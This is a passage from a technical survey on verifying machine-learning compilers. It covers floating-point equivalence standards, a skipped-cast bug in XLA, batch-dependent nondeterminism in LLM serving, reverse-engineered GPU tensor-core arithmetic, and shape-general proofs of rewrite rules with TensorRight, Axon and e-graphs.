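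A bound wide enough to allow every legitimate reordering also allows some bugs. Two correct float32 kernels could differ by up to 0.049% on the sum of 4,096 positive numbers. If the numbers are all equal, a kernel that leaves one out is off by 0.024%, so a checker using this bound would accept it. Driscoll and colleagues mention an optimisation that wrongly omits a clipping step, which limits values to a set range. The optimisation may look acceptable on some test inputs and still make the model less accurate.

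Small differences can also grow as a program runs, as in the softmax sum that PyTorch rounded down to 0 without its compiler and to 1 with it. A bound on the difference for one operator therefore does not bound the difference for the whole model. Tolerating differences can be a security risk, since a 2025 study found that an attacker can exploit the small numerical changes an unmodified compiler introduces to alter a model's behaviour.

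*Equality over the real numbers* means that two programs compute the same mathematical function when every value is treated as a real number and every operation as exact. This standard ignores rounding, so the order of additions doesn't matter. Driscoll and colleagues use it to compare a textbook softmax with the "online" version in FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for the attention step of language models. The online version reads the inputs once and keeps a running maximum m and a running denominator d. When a larger input v arrives, it replaces d by d · exp(m − v) + 1 and m by v. These corrections cancel in exact arithmetic, so both versions compute the same function, though their floating-point outputs differ. Several tools that check graph rewrites or GPU kernels use this standard.

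Equality over the real numbers forbids changes to the mathematical function, such as replacing an exponential with a polynomial approximation, but it misses every fault that comes from rounding or overflow. A compiler that removed the subtraction of the maximum from softmax would count as correct, although the compiled program would overflow on an input of 100. A compiler that silently ran a float32 model in float16 would also count as correct, because converting a number to a less precise format does nothing over the reals.

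Under *equality with uninterpreted operations*, a prover assumes only that each operation returns equal results for equal inputs. It treats addition, for example, as an unknown function, add, so it can't prove that add(add(a, b), c) equals add(a, add(b, c)). It can accept fusion, changes of memory layout and the removal of unused results, as long as the same operations still receive the same inputs. Since such a proof holds for every possible meaning of add, it also holds for rounded addition, and the two outputs agree bit for bit, provided both programs use the same implementation of add. The proof doesn't detect faults in that implementation.

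Without further assumptions, even x · 1 and x don't count as equal under this standard. The prover can add such equalities as axioms, but the proof guarantees equal bits only if each one holds for rounded arithmetic. For ordinary numbers, a + b = b + a still holds after rounding, but associativity can fail.

| Standard | What a proof establishes | What it forbids | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
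| Bit for bit | the same output bits on every input | nearly every optimisation that changes rounding | faults that both programs share |
| Within an error bound | outputs at most ε apart | changes that cause an error above ε | shared faults, and any fault smaller than ε |
| Over the real numbers | the same mathematical function | approximations and changes to the formula | shared faults, overflow, rounding and lost precision |
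| Uninterpreted operations | the same operations on the same inputs | reordering and algebraic simplification | faults inside an operation that both programs use |

Neither bit-for-bit equality nor equality over the reals implies the other. A float16 program that computes 2048 + 1 and one that returns 2048 produce the same bits but are different functions over the reals. A safety specification such as "every output row sums to 1 within a small tolerance" requires an analysis of rounding errors as well as equality over the reals, because the chip does not perform the exact calculation.

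### The cast that XLA skipped

Google's engineers ran into a case where these standards lead to opposite verdicts. Cano and colleagues describe a program that rounds a float32 tensor x to float16, converts the result back, and subtracts it from x:

r = x − float32(float16(x))

The residual r is the part of x that the rounding removed. If x is 2049, it rounds to 2048 in float16 and r is 1. Developers use residuals when they train a model to run in low precision, and when they represent one precise number as the sum of several less precise ones. On the TPU, r was exactly 0 for all 131,072 elements of the tensor, while on the reference platform r was nonzero for at least 93.7% of them.

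The two conversions, or casts, were still in the optimised computation graph. But XLA's default precision policy keeps a fused kernel's intermediate values in 32-bit registers, so the compiler skipped both casts when it generated the kernel's code, and the chip computed x − x. Engineers restored the skipped rounding when they split the kernel, because the intermediate tensor then passed through 16-bit memory and lost its extra digits.

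One could reasonably call this a permitted policy, because the extra digits usually bring a result closer to the exact one, and the correct value of r over the real numbers is 0. A tolerance check may not detect a problem either. For x between −1 and 1, the true residual is at most about 0.00024, below the limit of 0.001 that Shen and colleagues used in their fuzzing.

On the other side, the programmer wrote the casts precisely because they round, and the output depended on whether the compiler happened to fuse the operations. The compiled program fails under both bit-for-bit equality and uninterpreted operations. Valpey, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication*, discuss a technique that shows what is at stake. It multiplies float32 matrices on hardware that accepts only float16 inputs. If A₁₆ and B₁₆ are the rounded matrices and R_A and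 R_B are their residuals, it computes

A · B = R_A R_B + A₁₆ R_B + R_A B₁₆ + A₁₆ B₁₆

A compiler that turned both residuals into zeros would leave only the last product, so the program would perform four multiplications but be only as accurate as if it had performed one.

Google forced the rounding in the affected kernel and left the policy in place elsewhere. This is a sensible repair, but it leaves open which rule a verifier should check. If "convert to float16" means "round the value here", B(S, v) for x = 2049 contains only the output 1, and the compiler was wrong. If it means "16 bits are enough for this value", the set contains both 0 and 1, so the compiler was right, but programmers cannot rely on these operations to obtain a residual. The graph is the same under both readings, so the specification must state which one applies before anyone can prove whether the compiler is correct.

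Google's agents found another skipped cast that leaves no such doubt. The program converts 1.75 to a whole number, which gives 1, converts it back, and computes the running total of four copies. The output should begin 1, 2, but the compiled program returned 1.75, 3.5 because an algebraic simplification had ignored the conversion. Cutting off the fraction changes the function even in exact arithmetic, so all four standards reject the compiled program unless the error bound is set absurdly high.

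### Why one model can give different outputs on one chip

A compiled model can return different bits for the same input on the same chip without being recompiled. A common explanation is that threads finish in an unpredictable order. An instruction called an atomic addition lets several threads add to the same memory location, each as soon as it is ready, so the order of the sum changes from run to run. Qiang and colleagues describe this for training, where the usual attention kernels use atomic additions to accumulate one of the gradients (the quantities the training algorithm uses to adjust the model).

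Atomic additions explain little of the variation users see in a language model's answers. Willison (2025) quotes a post in which the company Thinking Machines Lab states that a model typically computes its answers without any atomic additions. The company attributes most of the variation to batch size, the number of requests a server processes together, which depends on how busy the server is.

The float16 example shows how one user's request can change another's output. Suppose the kernel adds 2048, 1 and 1 for one user. In a large batch there is enough work for the whole chip, so one group of threads adds all three numbers from left to right and gets 2048. If the request is alone, the kernel splits the sum to keep more of the chip busy. One group takes 2048, another adds 1 and 1, and the total is 2050. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) identify several choices that can depend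 on the batch, including how many pieces an attention kernel splits its sum into, how large its tiles are, and which algorithm adds up partial results from different GPUs. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) examined kernels by family and confirmed that outputs depended on the batch in at least half of the attention kernels to which the test applied.

These effects can change a model's final answers. Xin and colleagues changed only the load on SGLang, a popular program for serving language models, and its answers changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. Such differences do more damage in reinforcement learning, where one program generates answers and another recomputes the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) to update the model. With standard settings, the two programs' probabilities matched bit for bit on only 1.0% to 47.7% of tokens. In one 16-bit run training collapsed,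 while a run with matching arithmetic stayed stable.

Other conditions vary besides batch size. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) call an inference system deterministic if, for a fixed model and configuration, the same prompt and the same initial state of the random sampler always produce bit-identical scores for the next token. They tested this by changing the batch, splitting prompts into chunks of different sizes, comparing newly generated tokens with the same tokens supplied as part of a prompt, and reusing stored results from earlier requests. The table shows how many pairs of outputs matched for Gemma3-4B. Both deterministic modes in the table use the attention kernel FlashAttention-3.

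| System | Batch | Chunks | Generated or supplied | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 70/296 | 0/90 | 5/384 | 3/14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant mode | 193/296 | 0/90 | 5/384 | 11/14 |
| SGLang, default | 81/296 | 42/90 | 5/384 | 2/14 |
| SGLang, deterministic mode | 206/296 | 70/90 | 5/384 | 10/14 |
| Vosti | 296/296 | 90/90 | 384/384 | 14/14 |

Both modes matched on every pair for another model, Llama3.1-8B, so passing the test on one model doesn't guarantee passing it on another. Gemma's mismatches came partly from an optimisation that uses the longest text in the batch to decide whether an attention kernel needs a certain mask. Qin and colleagues don't call the mismatches bugs, since the modes may serve their intended purpose without matching every bit.

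The proof for the Vosti system relies on uninterpreted operations. The server part of the proof treats each kernel as an unknown function of a single request's data and shows that batching, scheduling and storage never change the function's input. For the kernels, an analyser uses an SMT solver to show that a request goes through the same operations in the same order, whatever else is in the batch. The proof assumes that the Triton compiler and the GPU are correct. It establishes only determinism, which a server that always returned zeros would also satisfy.

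### The price of determinism

The measured overhead of determinism varies widely with the kernels and the workload. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the overhead of Thinking Machines Lab's original kernels at about 61.5%, and at about 34.35% after SGLang's developers had integrated them. *CoRun* (2026) reports an overhead of up to 36.2× for individual matrix products. It proposes instead padding each batch to a fixed shape and keeping most of the fast kernels, because their results seldom depend on a request's position in the batch. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for a deterministic answer can slow down all the other requests in the batch. In its experiment, total throughput fell by 56%.

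In tests by Xin and colleagues, SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.59 to 6.34 times as long per output token as the default, and vLLM's took 2.83 to 10.3 times as long. Their own system, Detent, took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. It keeps fast kernels that already give the same result in any batch, and fixes in advance the few values through which the batch could affect which kernel is chosen. Vosti generates tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes but is slower than SGLang's deterministic modes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant kernels built for both training and inference, and calls their overhead in generating text negligible.

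In training, most of the slowdown from fixing the order of addition comes from the backward pass of attention, which computes the gradients. Qiang and colleagues report that FlashAttention-3 loses up to 37.9% of its throughput in this pass when run in deterministic mode, because groups of threads must wait their turn to add. Scheduling the work so that fewer groups wait made the pass up to 1.28 times as fast. *FoldAttention* (2026) reports a smaller slowdown, with deterministic FlashAttention-3 and FlashAttention-4 taking 24% and 19% longer than their ordinary versions. With FoldAttention's own deterministic kernel, the time for a complete training step of a billion-parameter model was within 0.5% of the time with nondeterministic kernels. Nearly all of these figures come from developers of competing methods, who chose the baselines and workloads, but these developers agree that the large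 early slowdowns were due to particular kernels and were not an unavoidable result of fixing the order of addition.

### The arithmetic that the manual leaves open

Fixing the order of operations makes one configuration repeatable, but it doesn't establish which bits a given chip should return. GPUs multiply matrices in circuits called tensor cores. A proof about output bits requires knowing their order of accumulation, their rounding and their treatment of very small inputs, but NVIDIA's PTX manual leaves all three unspecified.

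Valpey and colleagues reconstructed these rules for three generations of GPUs, Volta, Turing and Ampere. They wrote down possible designs as logical formulas and asked an SMT solver for inputs on which two designs would give different results. Running those inputs on a real GPU showed which design to discard. On Volta and Turing, one output element is the sum of four products of float16 numbers and a previous total, and the surviving model computes it as follows:

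1. Multiply each pair exactly. The product of two 11-digit numbers has at most 22 binary digits, so it fits into the 24 digits of float32.
2. Find the largest exponent among the five terms.
3. Shift the other terms to match it, and discard every digit that falls off the end.
4. Add the terms, with three spare digits at the top for carries and no adjustment of the partial sums in between.
5. Convert the total to float32, or round it to the nearest float16 number if the program asks for float16.

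Ampere adds eight products at a time and keeps one of the digits otherwise dropped in step 3. By these rules, the terms 2²⁴, 1 and 1 sum to 16,777,216 on Volta and Turing, because both ones are lost in the shift. On Ampere, they sum to 16,777,218 because the extra digit preserves both ones. On all three architectures, the order of the terms within one such instruction does not affect the result.

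The solver found inputs for which the tensor cores don't round towards zero, contrary to what earlier researchers had concluded from hand-made tests. For example, rounding 2 − 2⁻⁴⁰ towards zero gives the next float32 number below 2, but Volta and Turing return exactly 2 because they drop the small term before subtracting. The error bound for sums given above assumes rounding to the nearest number after each addition, so it doesn't apply to tensor cores as it stands.

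A newer version of the residual technique for float32 matrices performs part of the addition outside the tensor cores to improve accuracy. Using the model, the solver took less than five minutes to find an input on which the older version is more accurate. The model also gives Ampere four spare digits for carries, but the search for an input to confirm this timed out after six hours.

The same PTX instruction can be carried out with different arithmetic on different chips. Valpey and colleagues found one matrix instruction that uses the tensor cores on Volta but becomes a series of ordinary multiply-add instructions, with different rounding, on Ampere. A definition of PTX that fixes its output bits would therefore have to be specific to the chip.

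Exponentials, sines and square roots go through another circuit, the multi-function unit. NVIDIA publishes error bounds for this unit's approximate instructions, but two circuits can satisfy the same bound and return different bits. In *SFU-Sim*, Xie and Su (2026) worked out the exact behaviour of 14 variants of these instructions from their outputs. For example, their model computes a power of two by splitting the exponent into a whole number and a fraction. The leading digits of the fraction select one of 64 segments, each with its own quadratic formula, and the model evaluates this formula with a slightly truncated square. The coefficients for all eight float32 functions take up less than 10 kilobytes.

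A function of one 32-bit number has only 2³² possible inputs, about 4.3 billion, so Xie and Su could test every one. They compared the model with an A100, an RTX 4060 and an RTX PRO 5000, from three different generations, and found no mismatch on the 12 variants that all three chips share. Two more variants, which take 16-bit inputs, also matched on the newest chip. For those chips and compiler settings, this is as close to a proof as observation can get. Exhaustive testing is infeasible for tensor cores, because even the smaller Volta instruction computes each output element from eight float16 inputs and a running total. The tensor-core model also covers generations only up to Ampere. Valpey and colleagues ran only preliminary experiments on the next generation, Hopper, which suggest that the hardware keeps still more digits when it aligns the terms.

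## Proving graph rewrite rules for every tensor shape

A compiler such as XLA improves a computation graph by applying rewrite rules, and claim C2 can fail if any rule it applies is wrong. Each rule is a statement about tensors that is short enough for an automatic prover to attempt. However, the statement has to hold for tensors with any number of axes of any length, so testing shapes one at a time can't cover them all.

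### What a rule states

A rule has a left side, a right side and often a precondition. The compiler searches the graph for a piece that matches the left side, checks the precondition, and substitutes the right side. Take padding, where pad(Y, a) places a zeros in front of Y:

pad(pad(Y, a), b) ⇒ pad(Y, a + b), if a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0

For Y = [7, 8], a = 2 and b = 1, both sides give [0, 0, 0, 7, 8], but the right side needs one operation instead of two. A negative amount removes entries, so with a = −1 and b = 1 the left side cuts off the 7 and then adds a zero, giving [0, 8], while the right side gives [7, 8]. The precondition excludes this case. It also excludes a = 2 and b = −1, where both sides give [0, 7, 8], so it is stricter than necessary. This only makes some programs slower, whereas a precondition that is too loose lets the compiler produce wrong results.

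Write L and R for the two sides and C for the precondition. By the definition that Arora, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *TensorRight*, use, a rule is valid if

for every choice of tensors and parameters: if C holds and L is a legal expression, then L = R.

XLA runs its algebraic simplifier, which contains hundreds of rewrites, every time it compiles a program. A wrong rule therefore miscompiles every program that contains its left side and meets its precondition. When Arora and colleagues wrote their paper, nobody had verified these rules. XLA's developers relied on unit tests and kept the rules narrower than they needed to be.

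### Checking rules on samples

In *TASO*, Jia, Padon and colleagues (2019) counted about 200 rules, taking up some 53,000 lines of code, in TensorFlow, Google's older machine-learning framework. Their system, TASO, generates rules automatically and checks them against axioms, which are basic facts about operators, such as that matrix multiplication distributes over addition. A rule that follows from the axioms holds for tensors of every shape, provided the axioms do. But Arora and colleagues point out that TASO checked the axioms only on small tensors of fixed size. If an axiom held for those and failed for larger ones, every rule derived from it would be suspect. New operators also need new axioms. TASO's language could express 14 of the XLA rules that Arora and colleagues examined, but 8 of those 14 required axioms that TASO lacked.

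PET, a system from 2021, also allows rewrites that are only partly correct. For instance, a faster way of processing an image may give the right values in the interior but wrong ones along an edge, which PET then corrects. To find where a rewrite is correct, PET divides the output into boxes within which a single linear formula describes every element. If the output has m axes, PET tests m + 1 positions in each box, which are enough for the same reason that two points determine a straight line. These few tests give a rigorous guarantee, but only for linear expressions and only for the particular shape tested.

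*Mirage* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) uses random tests for a larger class of programs. It searches for faster GPU programs and compares each candidate with the original on random inputs from a finite field. The simplest finite field is the set of whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is prime and every result is reduced to its remainder on division by p. Addition, multiplication and division (except by zero) are exact in a finite field, so the test needs no tolerance for rounding.

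The method builds on a standard result about polynomials. If two programs only add and multiply, the difference between their outputs is a polynomial in the inputs. If this polynomial has degree d and is not identically zero over the field of p elements, a random input makes it zero with probability at most d/p, and k independent tests all fail to detect the difference with probability at most (d/p)ᵏ. For example, suppose the original program computes (x + y)z and a faulty rewrite computes xz + y. The difference is y(z − 1), which has degree 2 and is zero only when y = 0 or z = 1. With p = 101, it is zero for 201 of the 10,201 possible pairs (y, z), or 1.97%, just under the bound of 2/101. The probability that ten independent tests all fail to detect the fault is below 10⁻¹⁷.

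Wu and colleagues extend this result to programs that also contain division and a limited use of exponentials, and they show that further testing can make the probability of error arbitrarily small. This probability comes from the checker's random choices, so the error bound holds even if miscompilations are deterministic or an adversary chooses the program, as long as the adversary cannot predict the random inputs. But a passed test applies only to one pair of programs with fixed shapes and in exact arithmetic, so it doesn't justify adding a general rule to a compiler.

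### A rule that fails when a list becomes a table

A rule can be correct for every tensor of one rank and wrong for tensors of the next rank. In an example constructed by Arora and colleagues, the left side keeps the first half of the tensor Y along each axis, rounding up if the length is odd. It then writes a zero to every remaining entry whose index is at least 1 on all axes. The right side keeps every second entry along each axis and then writes zeros in the same way.

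Let Y be the list [1, 2, 3, 4]. The left side keeps [1, 2] and the right side keeps [1, 3], and after the zeros both are [1, 0]. The same happens with every list, because only the entry at index 0 survives. Now let Y be a table with 4 rows and 4 columns, filled row by row with the numbers 1 to 16:

| | Entries kept | After writing zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Left side | rows (1, 2) and (5, 6) | rows (1, 2) and (5, 0) |
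| Right side | rows (1, 3) and (9, 11) | rows (1, 3) and (9, 0) |

The entry in the first row and second column has the indices (0, 1). One index is 0, so neither side overwrites the entry, and the results differ. A prover that checked only lists, even lists of every length, would have accepted this rule, and the compiler would then have miscompiled tables.

Arora and colleagues show that a finite number of proofs is enough to cover every rank, because any failure at a high rank can be turned into a failure at a low one. Suppose the example rule fails for a tensor of rank 3 at the position (0, 0, 1), where the left side reads Y[0, 0, 1] and the right side reads Y[0, 0, 2]. If we delete the last axis, the position becomes (0, 0), where both sides read the same entry, and the failure disappears. If we instead delete one of the first two axes, the position becomes (0, 1), where the left side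 reads Y[0, 1] and the right side reads Y[0, 2]. We can give these entries the two values that differed at rank 3, so the rule also fails at rank 2.

We cannot reduce the failure to rank 1, because it needs two axes. One must have index 0, which keeps the entry from being overwritten, and the other must have index 1, which makes the two sides read different places. Checking ranks 1 and 2 is therefore enough to settle this rule for all ranks.

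### The sufficient rank

To apply this argument to other rules, TensorRight needs a way to write a rule without fixing the number of axes. XLA's general matrix product, for example, can sum over several axes at once. If it multiplies tensors of shape (2, 3, 4, 5) and (6, 3, 4, 5), summing over the axes of length 3 and 4 and treating the axis of length 5 as a batch, the result has shape (2, 5, 6). The axes of length 3 and 4 have the same role, and the operator would treat a third such axis the same way. TensorRight combines such axes into an aggregated axis, a set that can hold any number of axes as long as every operator in the rule treats them alike. Some sets must contain the same number of axes, and TensorRight puts these into one rank class. For example, adding a tensor to its transpose makes sense only if the two sets of axes that change places contain the same number of axes.

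Arora and colleagues then define each operator mathematically, by a formula for the output's value at any position i. A slice with a given start and step, for instance, returns Y[start + i × step]. They believe that nobody had previously formalised a sizeable share of the operators in a production tensor compiler. With these definitions, a program can work out both sides of a rule at an arbitrary position. For the padding rule it gets

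left: if i ≥ b, then (if i − b ≥ a, then Y[i − a − b], else 0), else 0

right: if i ≥ a + b, then Y[i − a − b], else 0

Here i, a and b are lists with one number per axis, and a condition such as i ≥ b is true only if it holds on every axis. The formulas are the same for any number of axes. They contain two different conditions, i ≥ b and i ≥ a + b, and one expression that reads Y.

Suppose a rule fails at some position in a tensor of high rank. We want to delete axes without changing the truth value of any condition or the value returned by any read. A true condition holds on all axes, so it stays true whichever axes we delete. A false condition fails on at least one axis, so it stays false if we keep one such axis. If two expressions read different entries of the same tensor, we keep an axis on which their positions differ, because otherwise both would read the same entry, which cannot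 hold two values. We can delete all other axes. The precondition still holds because it applies to each axis separately.

If a rule with one rank class has m conditions and reads its only tensor through n different expressions, we therefore never need to keep more than

k = m + n(n − 1)/2

axes, and k is a sufficient rank. If there are several tensors, the second term is added up over them, and k is always at least 1. The theorem states that the rule is valid for every rank if and only if it is valid for all ranks from 1 to k. The padding rule has m = 2 and n = 1, so k = 2. The rule that failed for tables has one condition and reads Y in two ways, which again gives 1 + 1 = 2.

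The sufficient rank may be larger than necessary. In the padding rule, a ≥ 0, so i ≥ a + b implies i ≥ b, and checking rank 1 would have been enough. If a rule has several rank classes, TensorRight computes k for each and checks every combination of ranks up to those limits.

For each combination, TensorRight sends queries to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be satisfied. In these queries, the axis lengths are unknown integers of any size, and the tensor is an unknown function from positions to values. The solver looks for lengths, parameters and values that satisfy the precondition but make the two sides differ in shape or in some entry. If it proves that none exist, the rule holds for all lengths at that rank.

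Sums need separate treatment because the number of terms is unknown. TensorRight leaves each sum unevaluated and tries to show that both sides of the rule add up the same terms. The user supplies a hint matching terms on the left to terms on the right, and the solver checks that the matching is one-to-one and that matched terms are equal.

### Folding padding into a convolution

The method also helps developers loosen preconditions. A convolution slides a small array of weights across its input. In XLA, the operator can first add l zeros before the input and h zeros after it. It can also spread the input out by a base dilation d, which inserts d − 1 zeros between neighbouring entries. Programs often apply a separate padding operator before the convolution, which adds l′ zeros before the input, h′ zeros after it and g zeros between neighbouring entries. An XLA rule removes this padding operator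 and lets the convolution do all the padding, with l + l′ zeros before and h + h′ after. The rule's precondition is that g = 0 and d = 1. In a source code comment about padding between entries, XLA's developers wrote that "we cowardly refuse to think about it".

Using TensorRight, Arora and colleagues proved a version without this precondition. The convolution's new settings are

zeros before: l + d × l′

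zeros after: h + d × h′

base dilation: d + d × g

If the input is [5, 6], with l′ = 1, h′ = 0 and g = 1, the padding operator returns [0, 5, 0, 6]. A convolution with d = 2, l = 1 and h = 0 then puts a zero between each pair of neighbours, which gives [0, 0, 5, 0, 0, 0, 6], and adds another in front, which gives [0, 0, 0, 5, 0, 0, 0, 6]. The combined operation gives the same result, because the formulas set 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 zeros in front and a dilation of 2 + 2 × 1 = 4, which puts three zeros between 5 and 6. The old rule added the two front paddings and would have put only two zeros in front.

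The developers had good reason to be careful, because Cano and colleagues found bugs in XLA's simplifiers, including invalid folding of dilated padding. With a prover, an engineer can propose a formula and get either a proof or a counterexample.

### What TensorRight proved about XLA

Arora and colleagues considered all 175 rules in XLA's algebraic simplifier. TensorRight's language could express 121 of them, and the tool proved 115. The table compares these results with those for TASO and PET, which check rules only for tensors of fixed size. Each cell gives the number of rules expressed, followed by the number proved or checked.

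| Type of rule | In XLA | TensorRight | TASO | PET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple arithmetic on each element | 56 | 46 / 45 | 11 / 5 | 11 / 11 |
| Exponentials, powers and similar | 10 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Sums, matrix products, convolutions | 22 | 20 / 17 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| Reshape and bitcast | 29 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 2 |
| Other changes of shape or position | 58 | 54 / 52 | 3 / 1 | 3 / 3 |
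| Total | 175 | 121 / 115 | 14 / 6 | 18 / 16 |

Of the 115 proofs, 108 took less than a second and the slowest took 23 seconds. For 110 rules, the proof needed to check only one combination of ranks. Engineers could run such a proof every time they change a rule, as they do with unit tests.

More than half of the 54 rules that TensorRight could not express use reshape or bitcast. Most of the others involve functions that solvers handle badly, such as logarithms, or operators that the team had not implemented, such as scatter. TensorRight could express another six rules but not prove them. Three exceeded the limit of ten seconds per query, mainly because they contain division or remainders, and the other three required laws about sums that TensorRight lacked. Of the rules it could express, TensorRight proved all 81 without preconditions but only 34 of the 40 with them. TASO and PET don't support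 preconditions, so they can't handle 61 of XLA's rules.

The proofs of the 17 rules about sums were not fully automatic. Thirteen needed the user's hint. In the other four, the user had to complete the argument because the solver could not confirm a one-to-one correspondence or none existed, for example because one side adds extra zeros. The remaining 98 proved rules required the user only to write the rule down.

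None of the 121 rules turned out to be wrong, although simplifiers and rewrites accounted for a quarter of the bugs in Google's later search. That search covered more of the compiler than this one simplifier, and some of the bugs it found are of kinds that a proof in TensorRight would not rule out.

### Where a proved rule can still go wrong

TensorRight models tensor elements as truth values, integers or real numbers, so its proofs about floating-point tensors establish equality over the real numbers and don't account for rounding. One XLA rule, for example, replaces the sum of two concatenated tensors with the sum of their separate totals, which can change the rounded result. The proofs also don't cover special values such as infinity and NaN. A rule that replaced x − x with 0 would be valid for all real numbers, but floating-point arithmetic returns NaN if x is infinite.

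TensorRight treats integers as unbounded, so it can miss bugs caused by overflow. The scatter bug at Google arose only because the list of positions wrapped around in 8-bit integers. Replacing the single write with a comparison is correct for unbounded integers, so TensorRight could have proved the rule if it had supported scatter, and the compiled program would still have written to two places. Cano and colleagues also found an overflowing index in nested slices. To catch such faults, a prover has to model integers with their actual width.

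The missing operators are harder to add. Reshape reads a tensor's entries in order and arranges them in a new shape. If it flattens a table with 3 columns into a list, the entry at row i and column j moves to position 3i + j. The proof of the sufficient rank requires deleting an axis without changing the rest of the formula, which we can't do here because the position depends on both indices and on the length of a row. Arora and colleagues note that some of XLA's reshape rules use only simpler cases of the operator, and they suggest supporting those. Proofs written by hand in the proof assistant Coq already cover rewrites with reshapes.

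A person transcribes each rule by hand from XLA's C++ into TensorRight's language, which takes about a dozen lines for a simple rule. TensorRight proves the transcription correct, but it doesn't verify the C++ that XLA runs to recognise the left side, test the precondition and build the replacement.

In the bug at Google, XLA ignored a conversion to whole numbers when it computed the running totals of 1.75. The rule involved simplifies running totals of a constant. If a tensor holds N copies of c, its running totals are c × [1, 2, …, N], so the compiler can write down the result without adding up the elements. XLA also looked for constants that had passed through a chain of type conversions. It compared only the types at the start and end of the chain, and if they matched, it ignored everything in between. In Google's test program, both were float32, so XLA missed the conversion to a 32-bit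 integer between them.

This bug came from the code that skips conversions, not from rounding or a reshape. Someone who transcribed the rule from its purpose would have written that the running totals of N copies of c are c × [1, 2, …, N]. That statement is true, but proving it would have left the bug in place, because the C++ also applied the rule to graphs with conversions, which the statement doesn't cover. If the person had included the conversions and defined them correctly, c = 1.75 would have been a counterexample. So attempting a proof would have exposed the bug only if a human had noticed that the code for skipping conversions was part of the rule. Google's agents fixed the code so that it applies each conversion to the constant in turn before multiplying.

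Compilers could avoid the copying by generating their C++ from the proved rule. Even then, proofs of all 175 rules would not establish C2, which also covers fusion and every other change the compiler makes to the graph at this stage.

### Proving each rewrite as the compiler finds it

*Axon* (Kothari, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) generates programs for Trainium, Amazon's AI chip, without a fixed list of rewrite rules. It swaps two neighbouring operators in a computation graph and uses an SMT solver to check whether the result is still the same. The check follows TensorRight's method for tensors of any size, but the rank has to be known. If the solver finds no proof, Axon discards the swap.

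One swap concerns a common step in language models, which scales each row i of a matrix X by a factor rᵢ and then multiplies by a weight matrix W. Axon moves the scaling to the end:

Σₖ (Xᵢₖ · rᵢ) · Wₖⱼ = rᵢ · Σₖ Xᵢₖ · Wₖⱼ

The factor rᵢ doesn't depend on k, so it can move outside the sum. The solver cannot derive this for sums of unknown length, so Axon supplies the distributive law as an axiom. The reordering is useful because Trainium can then compute rᵢ on one unit while another multiplies the matrices. Mirage had found a similar reordering for NVIDIA GPUs, where the new program ran up to 1.9 times as fast as existing hand-written kernels.

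Axon rejects a swap that replaces silu(X) · G with silu(X · G), where silu(x) = x · σ(x) and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). For X = 1 and G = 2, the two expressions equal about 1.46 and 1.76, so the rejection is right. But the solver treats σ as an unknown function, so it would also fail to prove a correct swap that depended on σ's properties. Rejecting a correct swap leaves the program slower than it could be but still correct.

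Axon uses the same kind of check to choose instructions. Trainium's matrix instruction computes aᵀb, so Axon has to find that transposing x first lets it compute xy. Compiler developers who know the hardware provide the instruction definitions. The proofs end at NKI, Amazon's language for writing kernels, and don't cover the company's proprietary Neuron compiler, which translates NKI into machine code.

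Kothari and colleagues also measured why provers avoid floating-point arithmetic. Checking the row-scaling swap took 0.15 seconds with real numbers and 247.75 seconds with the solver's floating-point theory, about 1,650 times as long. Axon may generate up to 30,000 candidate programs for one kernel, so it uses real numbers for the proofs and tests the compiled candidates on the chip with random float32 inputs. A candidate passes if every output satisfies

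|output − reference| ≤ 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁴ × |reference|

The tests also cover the Neuron compiler and the chip, which the proofs don't, but only for the inputs and shapes that Axon tries. As with the fuzzers, the absolute part of the tolerance can hide faults in very small outputs.

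## Equality saturation: finding faster graphs and proving two graphs equal

A compiler with a proof for each of its rewrite rules still has to choose which rules to apply and in what order. Most compilers apply them one at a time, and each replacement discards the old version of the graph, along with any pattern in it that a better rule would have matched. Equality saturation avoids this choice by keeping the old and new versions side by side. It can also show that two existing graphs compute the same function, which is useful because developers often make mistakes when they divide a large model among many chips.

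### How one rule blocks another

Take a program that multiplies an input x by two weight matrices A and B and adds the results, xA + xB. Suppose the compiler has two rules:

M: xA and xB ⇒ first(P) and second(P), where P = x · join(A, B)

D: xA + xB ⇒ x(A + B)

Rule M places A and B side by side and computes one large product, whose two halves are xA and xB. This is often faster than computing two small products. Rule D is better still, because the weights of a finished model don't change and the compiler can therefore compute A + B in advance, leaving only one small product for the chip.

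If the compiler applies M first, the program becomes first(P) + second(P). This is faster, but the left side of D no longer occurs, so the compiler can't apply D, which would have improved the program more. Applying D first would solve the problem here, but with hundreds of rules, no fixed order suits every program. TASO, the system that generates its own rules, tries many sequences of rules and backtracks from poor ones. In *Equality Saturation for Tensor Graph Superoptimization*, Yang, Phothilimthana and colleagues (2021) point out that such a search still depends on the order of the rules and often covers only a small part of the possible graphs.

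### Growing an e-graph

An e-graph stores many equal versions of a program in groups called e-classes. Each e-class contains one or more e-nodes, which are operators whose inputs are e-classes rather than particular expressions, so an e-node can use any version of an input. The table shows the e-graph for xA + xB at the start and after each rule.

| E-class | At the start | After rule M | After rule D |
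|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | x | x | x |
| c2 | A | A | A |
| c3 | B | B | B |
| c4 | c1 · c2 | c1 · c2, first(c8) | c1 · c2, first(c8) |
| c5 | c1 · c3 | c1 · c3, second(c8) | c1 · c3, second(c8) |
| c6 (output) | c4 + c5 | c4 + c5 | c4 + c5, c1 · c9 |
| c7 | | join(c2, c3) | join(c2, c3) |
| c8 | | c1 · c7 | c1 · c7 |
| c9 | | | c2 + c3 |

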